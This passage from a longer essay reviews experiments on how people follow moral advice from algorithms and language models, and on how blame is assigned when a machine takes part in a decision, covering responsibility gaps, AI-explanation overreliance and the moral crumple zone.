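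These participants were judging who ought to decide. Someone may think that a machine should not decide who gets a kidney and still be swayed by its recommendation. Experiments on moral advice test whether such recommendations sway people.

### Advice from an algorithm trained on criminals

In March 2021, Krügel and colleagues gave Americans recruited online a choice between friendship and duty. Some played a recruiter choosing between a friend and a stranger. The recruiter thought the stranger was the better candidate but felt obligated to her friend. Others played a prosecutor choosing whether to raid a friend's firm or a stranger's, or a health official with one free place on the waiting list for a kidney.

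A random draw determined whether each participant was advised that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would favour the stranger. The researchers counted anything below 50 as a decision to favour the friend.

In the first experiment, the advice came either from an impartial human adviser or from an algorithm that imitated such advisers' judgments. In the second, the researchers told participants that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated the moral judgments of convicted criminals.

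| Adviser | Favoured the friend when advised it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when advised it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

People disregarded the criminal's advice, but followed the algorithm that copied criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. Hiding the basis of the algorithm's advice also made no significant difference. However, the opaque algorithm's effect on people's decisions was only marginally significant, and in the kidney version its advice hardly mattered.

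The contrast in the last two rows is less certain than it looks, because the researchers ran the algorithm conditions before the human criminal conditions and so did not randomly assign participants between them. About 40 percent of those advised by the algorithm were men, compared with more than 60 percent of those advised by the criminal. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes. Participants may also have had a sensible reason to treat the two advisers differently. One criminal might give bad advice out of spite, while a system built on the judgments of many convicts might reflect what most people, including convicts, know about right and wrong.

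Information that made the algorithm look worse did not reduce its influence, which counts against the idea that participants followed it out of informed trust. It isn't clear that they wanted an excuse either, because the advice worked almost equally well in both directions. Someone looking for an excuse to help her friend would have followed the advice when it allowed this and ignored it when it did not. Compared with people who had the criminal's advice, which had no effect, those with the algorithm's advice moved about 9 points towards the friend when it allowed this and about 7 points towards the stranger when it did not.

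Krügel and colleagues suggest another motive that would explain this. They argue that choosing between friendship and duty is a burden and that following the advice relieves it, so people may assume that the algorithm is trustworthy. On this account, participants want to be rid of the decision and don't much mind how it turns out. That would be a form of responsibility shifting, but the researchers offered it as a conjecture and did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

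Answers to the follow-up questions give little support to the idea that participants were shifting responsibility onto the algorithm. Only about a quarter said that they would have judged differently without the advice, while more than half thought that most other participants would have. People who wanted to put the decision on the algorithm would have had reason to admit its influence, but these participants mostly claimed the decision as their own.

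Participants also had little opportunity to use the advice to excuse their choices to others, unlike an official who expects an audit. As part of their role, they were told that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. The friend and the stranger were imaginary, and everyone earned a flat $1.25.

### When the machine gives reasons

Advice that comes with reasons may work differently. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study from the Russian bank Sberbank's neuroscience laboratory, Venerina, Koch and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. Participants faced 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. On 12 of these, the answers they heard before giving their own went against what a control group usually chose.

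One group of participants heard the answers from six people on a video call, all working for the experimenters. A second group heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system, but a hidden assistant was playing a recording. The third group heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The researchers scored how far each person's answers were from those that full conformity would predict, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The first two did not differ significantly, but both differed significantly from the third. The groups had only about 40 people each, and the paper is confusing about how the researchers derived the predicted answers, but the interviews afterwards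 fit the scores. People who had heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained, while those who had heard reasons tended to credit it with knowledge of ethics.

Participants said their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so much of that conformity was only public. With the AI, the figure was 2.6 percent when it gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it did not. One participant who disregarded the AI's answers when they came without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" and added that a crowd might judge him. People therefore followed the AI because its reasons, even if bad, had persuaded them, or at least because they were content to adopt its view, rather than to avoid being judged.

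In Krügel's experiments, advice swayed people even without an argument. Perhaps this is because there are reasons to favor both friendship and duty, so advice in either direction is easy to accept. Most of Venerina's participants thought the advice they heard was wrong, and they needed an argument before they would change their minds.

### The 228 evaluators

Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested written AI explanations on real decisions and found that they made people comply more without improving their judgments. Many AI policies are based on the assumption that explanations also help people catch an AI's mistakes, since a bad argument can reveal a bad recommendation.

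Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 entries to the 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In this first round of judging, evaluators decided whether each entry met a minimum standard. They worked without AI help, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with both that recommendation and a written rationale for it. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions.

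GPT-4 produced both the recommendation and the rationale by predicting plausible text, so the rationale was not a record of how the model had reached its recommendation. An evaluator who checked the rationale was checking whether the recommendation could be defended, and a language model can write a defense of almost any recommendation.

Evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without a written rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, such as whether an entry met a factual requirement, but on subjective criteria evaluators followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it included a rationale. Experts were as susceptible to the AI recommendations as the volunteers were.

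The difference between the two kinds of criteria resembles what Haisley and Weber found about ambiguous lotteries. In both cases, people had more room to adopt a view when several were defensible. But Haisley and Weber's dictators gained from the convenient view, while the evaluators had nothing obvious to gain from failing a good entry. Someone with no firm opinion on a subjective question should also be more open to an argument about it than someone who has just checked a fact.

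*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper presenting a later version of the research, covered 3,002 screening decisions. According to the abstract of the working paper with the same title, reproduced on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), agreement with the AI rose by 19 percentage points, and the increase was largest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without, judged against in-depth assessments by experts. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions, and it may have led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

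Press accounts of the 2026 version are harsher. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. Explanations made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so to reject entries that the expert panel wanted to advance. These results do not show that evaluators given explanations judged worse than evaluators with no AI.

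Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same version, reports that evaluators working without AI matched its recommendation in 54 percent of cases, while those who saw the recommendation agreed with it in roughly 75 percent, with or without a rationale. If nobody moved away from the AI's view, seeing the recommendation reversed about 21 of every 46 decisions that would have gone against it, a little under half.

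Much of this is consistent with laziness. The evaluators had many entries to screen, and the researchers attribute the overreliance to the heavy mental load of screening them quickly. According to the 2026 paper that Wright quotes, the explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Data on mouse clicks in the first version give this some support. Evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. But someone who already doubts a recommendation will click around for evidence against it, so the doubt may have caused the clicks.

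Evaluators may also have been sincerely persuaded, since reading a fluent argument against an entry can make someone think less of it. A third possible explanation is that they wanted a justification, because a rejection is easy to defend when a reason has already been supplied. Okoone's summary mentions this as one way explanations could tilt people towards rejecting. The researchers did not vary whether evaluators would have to answer for their decisions, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who wanted a justification from those who found the argument convincing.

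### Effort and fluency

Other experiments suggest that whether people follow an AI's advice depends a good deal on how much effort it takes to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier study that asked people to answer questions about a passage with the help of an AI's summary and an explanation of it. Checking the explanation was as much work as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Vasconcelos was not surprised, and expected people to engage with explanations that are simpler than the task. For example, a caseworker has less work to do if the explanation points to the exact payslip than if it gives her three paragraphs about patterns of income.

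Steven Shaw of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author call the extreme form of offloading thinking to AI "cognitive surrender". In ordinary offloading, such as using a map, people stay in charge, but in surrender, Shaw told TIME, "you're just following". According to Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time. Wrong answers on these reasoning tasks harmed nobody, so the finding shows how much people can defer to AI even when they have no blame to avoid, much as Skitka's flight task did with simpler automation.

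Explanations can also make good advice more useful. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses and paid them according to how they did. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. With an AI that is right in 80 percent of cases, the students would gain about 2.5 points overall, but they would diagnose the other 20 percent less accurately than they would without explanations.

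A student who is paid for accuracy and still follows a wrong explanation has been misled. She has nothing to gain from the mistake, so it can be explained without assuming that she wanted something to blame or held a self-serving belief. Laziness could play a part, but paying her for accuracy should have reduced it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment, varied how persuasive the explanations were. The degree of persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to accuracy, compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this needs a further test.

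These experiments gave people explanations whether or not they wanted them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied loan decisions and found that some people decline explanations when they have a choice and profit from not knowing.

### Advice that fits what people already think

If people follow advice out of honest trust or laziness, they should treat it the same way whatever it recommends. In three experiments from the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for what they call selective adherence, where people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype and disregard it when it doesn't.

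In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs that it might be wrong. They followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's. A second experiment with 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result. Skitka's flight task could not test this difference because it had no human adviser. These results suggest that people don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts, at least for predictions about people that an expert could also make.

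The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that agreed with stereotypes about a group, but again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The experiments found selective adherence among members of the public but not among civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no measurements from before the scandal, so officials may always have differed from the public. The civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

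Political views can affect deference in a similar way. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) ran three experiments with 804 participants, who read about a reliable AI system that had detected something unusual in a person's decisions. In one story, a bank's loan manager was unusually likely to turn down mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, a judge ruled against companies in pollution cases far more often than average. Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was fair.

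People responded better to the system's verdict when it suited their politics, even after Liu and Moore accounted for how positive each person was about AI in general. They conclude that AI would make a poor mediator in moral disputes, since each side would accept the verdicts it liked.

Their participants gained nothing by accepting a verdict, except perhaps the satisfaction of being right, and some of this pattern could be rational. Suppose an AI correctly identifies biased and unbiased judges 80 percent of the time. If it flags a judge as biased, someone who had thought there was a 70 percent chance of bias should now think it about 90 percent likely, and someone who started at 30 percent should now think it about 63 percent likely. The second person will be less eager for an investigation, even though both consider the AI equally accurate.

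Disagreement about values can have the same effect, since a participant who thinks that polluters deserve to lose may see no reason to investigate. Such disagreement explains the ratings of trust and fairness less well, though people reasonably doubt a source that contradicts their well-founded beliefs. Liu and Moore compared people with different prior opinions and did not vary what anyone stood to gain, so their results do not show that the beliefs were self-serving.

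The stereotype experiment has the same weakness. A participant who already thinks badly of a group will find a bad prediction about one of its members more believable, so she may follow it out of prejudice without needing it as an excuse. The score served as cover if she acted on her prejudice only because she had a number to point to, but if she would have made the same decision anyway, it changed only how she could justify that decision afterwards. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with people who get no advice.

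### Advice that pays

People can also profit from following advice. In an experiment that Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2024, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Before reporting, some read advice that encouraged honesty and others read advice that encouraged lying. People had written some of the texts, and a language model had generated the others.

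Advice to lie made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. People who followed advice to save effort, or because they trusted the adviser, would have followed both kinds. The participants also didn't need the advice to know what the die showed, because they had just seen it. The results are what we would expect if people followed advice that gave them permission to lie and ignored advice to be honest.

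The result can still be explained without assuming that people used the advice as an excuse. People who thought lying was rare may have learned from the advice that it was acceptable, or at least ordinary, while honest people had less to learn from advice to be honest. But this explanation is close to the excuse one, since people often excuse their own conduct by pointing to what others do.

Advice from the model corrupted people as much as advice from a person, whether or not they were told which they were reading. The experiment is good evidence that people use advice selectively when it benefits them, but it provides no evidence that a machine is a better excuse than a person.

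Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found in *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) that people left a machine's error uncorrected when it benefited them. Human overseers are in the same position when they profit from the errors they are supposed to catch. For example, a benefits office that makes money from wrongful debts has little reason to look for them.

Leaving an error alone also takes the least effort and, like leaving the button unclicked in the dictator game, may feel innocent. Ruling out these explanations requires comparing errors that benefit the overseer with equally visible errors that hurt her. A lazy overseer would leave both alone. One who promptly corrects the errors that hurt her but leaves the ones that benefit her is using the machine's mistakes to get something she might not have taken on her own initiative. She isn't deferring to the machine out of trust, since she knows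 it is wrong.

People scored by an algorithm can use the score in the same way as the officials who read it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), Kevin Bauer and Andrej Gill told people their algorithmic scores, which predicted how they would behave. The scores were fundamentally wrong, but people's behaviour moved towards them. Part of this shift occurred only when the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert, whereas using a machine made no difference in the die-rolling experiment.

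Bauer and Gill attribute that difference to how people interpret the motives of someone who overrides their score. Suppose a borrower has a poor score and a lender gives her the loan anyway. If the score came from a human expert, she might take the lender's decision as a sign of personal trust and feel obliged to live up to it. If it came from an algorithm, she might think the lender merely has a low opinion of algorithms and feel that she owes him less.

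They offer two explanations for the general drift towards the score. One is anchoring, in which a number that people have seen pulls their later judgments and choices towards it. The other is moral wiggle room, in which a borrower with a poor score can tell herself that nobody expected her to repay. Anchoring should pull people up to a score that is too high as readily as down to one that is too low, but moral wiggle room can explain only why people behave worse.

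## 2018 to 2026: who is blamed when a machine took part

Most people in these experiments had to justify their choices only to themselves. A caseworker facing her supervisor, or a company facing angry customers, needs others to accept the machine as an excuse. Philosophers discussed for years whether others should accept it before experimenters tested whether they do.

### The responsibility gap

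Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who follows the maker's specifications when using a machine accepts responsibility for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine departs from those specifications. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer. Sometimes nobody is at fault. For example, a technician on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and lose it in a hole. Society doesn't hold the technician responsible and bears the cost collectively.

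Matthias thought learning machines would produce many more such cases. If the Mars vehicle steers itself, using its own records of which ground was easy to cross, and drives into the hole, the operator has given no command. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the decisive data only after it landed. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so its errors are part of how it works rather than a defect that someone failed to fix. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. He thought society must either accept the gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

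Many philosophers object that designers and users remain responsible. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) surveys their arguments. Some say designers and manufacturers should take responsibility for harm done by their tools. Others say supervisors and users should take responsibility for deploying them, particularly in war. Still others doubt that there is a responsibility gap, because moral institutions can adapt to new technology.

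These objections concern an earlier decision than the one Matthias had in mind. The building's owner can predict that a lift that experiments will sometimes strand somebody, even if she cannot predict whom or when, and she chose to install it. Matthias grants part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

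The benefits office is in a similar position. If its fraud model is wrong about one flagged family in five, the managers don't know which families those will be, but they know there will be some, and they decide how much checking to require. Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is a harder case, because he imagines it in rural areas with no expert to check it. Even there, someone decided that an unchecked program was better than no diagnosis, and that person can be asked why.

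Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because human morality is often tragic. Suppose two patients with equal claims need the last bed in intensive care. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years about the death of the one she turned away, and if she asks a colleague to choose, she passes the burden on. Danaher holds that autonomous machines allow a less harmful kind of delegation, but only if we accept that some of their decisions will leave a responsibility gap.

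Letting a machine choose may spare a doctor an unfair burden. This argument works best when every option is bad and nobody could have avoided the choice. But a manager who closed half the beds to save money would also like people to see the shortage as an unavoidable tragedy, and the machine's choice may distract them from the manager's decision.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the debate to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Experiments can show whether people resent a decision less when a machine took part in it, but they cannot settle that older debate.

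### Delegating to a machine

When the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. According to *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), this did little to calm the public. Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's cartel office, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". The paper examines whether companies can avoid blame this way.

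In an experiment that Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl published in 2018, participants could delegate a mathematical task that affected someone else's pay. They were less willing to delegate it to a machine than to a person, and impartial observers rewarded them less for delegating to a machine. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor participants' trust in it explained the aversion.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people at a German university ten visual puzzles to solve in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The experimenters drew one of the ten answers at random and paid the bonus if it was right. For about half of the participants, the delegate was another person in the room. For the others, it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room did. These participants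 saw the algorithm's record before they chose.

The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth €4. These judges set an amount in advance for each possible case, and on average they added to the decision-maker's pay in all of them:

| Outcome and type of delegate | Added if the decision-maker used their own answers | Added if the decision-maker delegated |
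|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, human delegate | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Wrong answer, machine delegate | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Right answer, human delegate | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Right answer, machine delegate | 23.8 | 27.0 |

Only the 4.4-point difference after a wrong answer from the machine was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

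The evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not test whether the 4.4 points that delegators gained with a machine differed from the 1 point they gained with a person. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Delegating to the machine also earned 3.2 points more after a right answer, though this was not significant. Perhaps the judges looked kindly on people who used the algorithm whatever the result, rather than accepting it as an excuse for a wrong answer.

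The decision-makers did not seem to expect any leniency. Fifty-six percent of those who could delegate to the algorithm did so, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference was not significant. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, which is consistent with wanting the other participant to get the bonus. The decision-makers gained nothing from a wrong answer, so they had no selfish choice to hide, unlike the dictators who delegated in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment.

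### Following a machine's advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, studied people who had a selfish choice to excuse. Their decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Others read no advice.

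A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and where it came from, but did not read it. Each evaluator had 70 points and could use up to 20 of them for punishment. The decision-maker lost three points for each one used.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.35 points if a person had written it and 4.33 if the AI had. Selfish advice therefore reduced the fine by about a fifth, from roughly 65 pence to 52. Decision-makers who ignored advice to be generous were punished more than those who had no advice, and again the source made no significant difference. The researchers had expected advice from a person to be the better excuse, and their sample was large enough that they would probably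 have detected a one-point difference.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators held her mostly responsible, giving human advisers 37.8 on average and the AI 35.7. They held her slightly more responsible after advice from the AI, but did not pay to punish her more.

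Some of the reduction in punishment may reflect approval of people who follow advice. Evaluators punished generous decision-makers a little more if they had gone against a person's selfish advice than if they had received none. But following advice reduced the punishment for selfish choices by 1.78 points and for generous ones by only 0.5, so general approval of following advice cannot explain the whole reduction.

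Lima and colleagues asked how much responsibility people assign to the AI itself. They ran two studies, each with about 200 Americans, who read the cases of eight real Florida defendants whom COMPAS had assessed. In one study, a judge took advice on bail from an AI program or from another judge. In the other, either the program or a judge made the decision. Participants rated eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, causing the outcome, having authority over the decision and being obliged to justify it.

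Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human in both roles and thought each had contributed similarly to the outcome. Blame was among the lowest ratings for both. Participants gave humans more of the responsibilities that come with a job, such as authority and a duty to protect the defendant's rights. When the AI made the decision, they expected it to justify itself as much as they would expect a human judge to.

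These results don't show that blaming the program helps the judge. In the advice study, the judge always followed the advice, but participants rated only the adviser. They may have blamed the judge as much as they would have without the advice, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), people who read about harm caused by AI systems blamed both the developers and the users heavily. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, judging a decision unfair or harmful increased blame for the developers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the machine. Blame for the machine depended mainly on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed. Those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the developers and users.

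Lima and colleagues also found that adding a simple explanation of the AI's decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone. If the explanation was openly discriminatory, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. So the public will not necessarily blame users more just because a system can explain itself, though an explanation may help investigators establish who was at fault.

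### Outrage at discrimination

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of how people react when an algorithm treats women unfairly. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that received many applications from women but hired almost none. An audit had found that the first screening stage rated women lower. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did this screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did.

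In the main test, which had 770 participants after exclusions, people rated their outrage at the discrimination at 61 out of 100 when the algorithm was responsible and 73 when the specialist was. The researchers called this the "algorithmic outrage deficit". Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. A smaller first sample had not produced a significant result, so the researchers recruited more people. They found the deficit again in several other samples, including one of 1,503 people in Britain, where it was weaker.

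An algorithm cannot dislike women, so it makes sense to be less angry at it. But whoever chose its training data or failed to check its ratings may have been careless or worse. If a company wants to use the algorithm as an excuse, the anger that matters is anger at the company.

One of the studies measured outrage before and after participants learned about the discrimination. At first they were more outraged by a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants (24 out of 100) than by one that used a specialist (11). Afterwards the figures were 64.5 and 60, which did not differ significantly. Bigman and colleagues point out that outrage increased less for the company that used the algorithm, though it ended at least as high.

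In another study, participants compared two companies that had discriminated, rating how much blame and punishment each deserved and how angry they felt at it. The company that used an algorithm scored 54, and the one that relied on a human scored 60. When both companies instead hired an unusually large number of women, the one that used an algorithm received less praise. In the last study, people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a human, had discriminated. A company may therefore be blamed somewhat less when it uses an algorithm, but not in every comparison.

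The deficit does not seem to come from ignorance about AI. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest difference, and those who said they knew the least showed none.

### Judging oneself

People may accept a machine's involvement as an excuse more readily for themselves than for others. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three studies with 1,259 participants. In one, 391 people imagined that they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode, and that the car had hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (strongest blame) to 50 (strongest praise), they rated themselves at −32.6 and Alex at −36.0. They also rated the car as more capable when it was their own (3.9 out of 7) than when it was Alex's (3.5).

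The car was the same in both stories, so this looks like a self-serving belief. The researchers took it to mean that people hold the AI more responsible for their own wrongs than for other people's. But they measured responsibility indirectly, with questions such as how well the car could feel what was happening around it, and a person can think a car senses its surroundings well without holding it responsible.

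In another study, 587 people imagined a dictator game in which they or someone called Riley split $10 after asking an AI system, Delphi, for moral advice. Delphi's developers had trained it to reflect most people's sense of right and wrong. The advice was either that keeping $8 was ethical or that it was unethical. Delphi had really produced both answers, since a change as small as a capital letter could reverse its advice.

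When people imagined keeping the $8 with Delphi's approval, they rated themselves at −11.6 and Riley at −20.8. When Delphi had called the split unethical, they were harsher on themselves (−18.2) than on Riley (−12.9). Approval therefore made people judge themselves less harshly and Riley more harshly. When money was at stake, Leib and colleagues found that evaluators were instead more lenient with strangers who had followed selfish advice. Perhaps people suspected Riley of asking Delphi only to get permission, but the Delphi study gives no direct evidence of that.

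The last study had 281 participants, who judged a selfish man or woman. When Delphi had approved the selfish behavior, they rated someone of their own gender at −0.5 and someone of the other gender at −7.6. Without Delphi, the ratings were −9.9 and −8.6, respectively. So people may extend the excuse to members of their own group.

All of these acts were imagined, and no version included a human adviser. Dong and Bocian mention both limitations. A friend who said that keeping $8 was fine might have been just as useful an excuse.

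*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* includes the missing comparison with a human partner, and its results are in the opposite direction. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank team that had made a harmful mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team consisted of an employee and either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100.

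Participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was human. One study varied whether the employee was the participant or someone called Jo. People who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility at 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human one, while Jo's responsibility was rated at 64 and 55. People were therefore easier on themselves than on Jo, by about 8 points with an AI and 10 with a human. This is consistent with Dong and Bocian's conclusion that people favour themselves, but it suggests that an AI partner does not increase this bias.

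Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 study of a dictator game with real consequences, in which players shared the decision with another person or with a machine. Players' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. Players made slightly fewer selfish choices with a machine, but that difference was not significant either.

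### Who judged, what was at stake and what the machine did

The experiments differ in ways that help to explain their conflicting results.

| Experiment | Who judged | Real money? | The machine's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gogoll and Uhl | Impartial observers | Yes | Did the task | Less reward for delegating to a machine than to a person |
| Feier and colleagues | The person affected | Yes | Did the task | More reward for delegating a bad outcome to a machine, but no clear difference from a human delegate |
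| Leib and colleagues | Outsiders | Yes | Advised | Same punishment as after human advice |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | The players themselves | Yes | Shared the decision | No clear difference in felt responsibility |
| Lima and colleagues (bail) | Outsiders | No | Advised or decided | Similar blame for the AI and a human in the same role |
| Bigman and colleagues | Outsiders | No | Screened applicants | Less outrage at the act, little or no less at the company |
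| Dong and Bocian | People judging themselves or others | No | Drove or advised | More lenient to themselves |
| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* | People judging themselves or others | No | Shared the work | More responsibility on the human than in a human team |

When money was at stake, replacing a person with a machine made little difference to blame, and the differences did not all favour the person who used the machine. The larger differences come from ratings of hypothetical cases, where participants paid nothing to assign blame. Leib and colleagues had the same people give ratings and pay to punish, and found a small difference in the ratings but not in the amounts paid.

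The machine's role matters because it affects how much control people think the human kept. A machine that only advises leaves the final choice to the user, which may be why evaluators assigned the user most of the responsibility. A machine that does the whole task leaves the user only the decision to use it. People might then excuse the user more, as Feier's judges may have done, or blame the user for choosing a machine at all, as Gogoll and Uhl's observers apparently did. Feier's judges had a bonus at stake and Gogoll and Uhl's observers were impartial, but the tasks also differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

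None of these experiments let a victim punish someone who had profited by having a machine make a selfish choice. Such an experiment would be the closest match to Bartling and Fischbacher's delegation game, in which delegating to another person shifted blame effectively. It would also resemble the case of a benefits director who saves money through a harsh scoring system.

### The moral crumple zone

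Even if a machine does not protect its user from blame, it may protect the people who built or bought it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how this happens. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

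Elish expected people to blame whoever was nearest, making that person a crumple zone, whereas Matthias expected a responsibility gap, in which nobody would be responsible. Feier and colleagues describe a related concern, which Danaher called the "retribution gap" in 2016. People who have been harmed want to punish someone, and if a machine caused the harm, they may find no suitable target and settle on a scapegoat.

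In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Some people in the state then attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had not done enough to guard against inattention. Her job was to watch a system that usually worked, which Parasuraman and Manzey had shown people do badly. An employer can thus create the conditions for a lapse that the operator is then blamed for.

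The results on human-AI teams fit Elish's idea. Participants thought the human employee had more autonomy than the AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they gave her. They seem to have reasoned that the AI only does what its designers and instructions allow, while a person can question or override it. An employee whose manager expects her to approve 200 loans a day has much less freedom to do that, and people who judge only from her job title may not know it.

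However, the scale in these studies let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI. Participants who believed that software cannot be responsible for anything had to blame the employee, because they could not blame the bank that paired the two or the company that sold the system. When Lima and colleagues asked about developers and users separately, participants blamed both. Investigators and journalists who ask only whether the caseworker or the computer made the mistake may create a crumple zone by leaving out the director who bought the system.

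## 2025 and 2026: vague instructions and hidden workings as two different excuses

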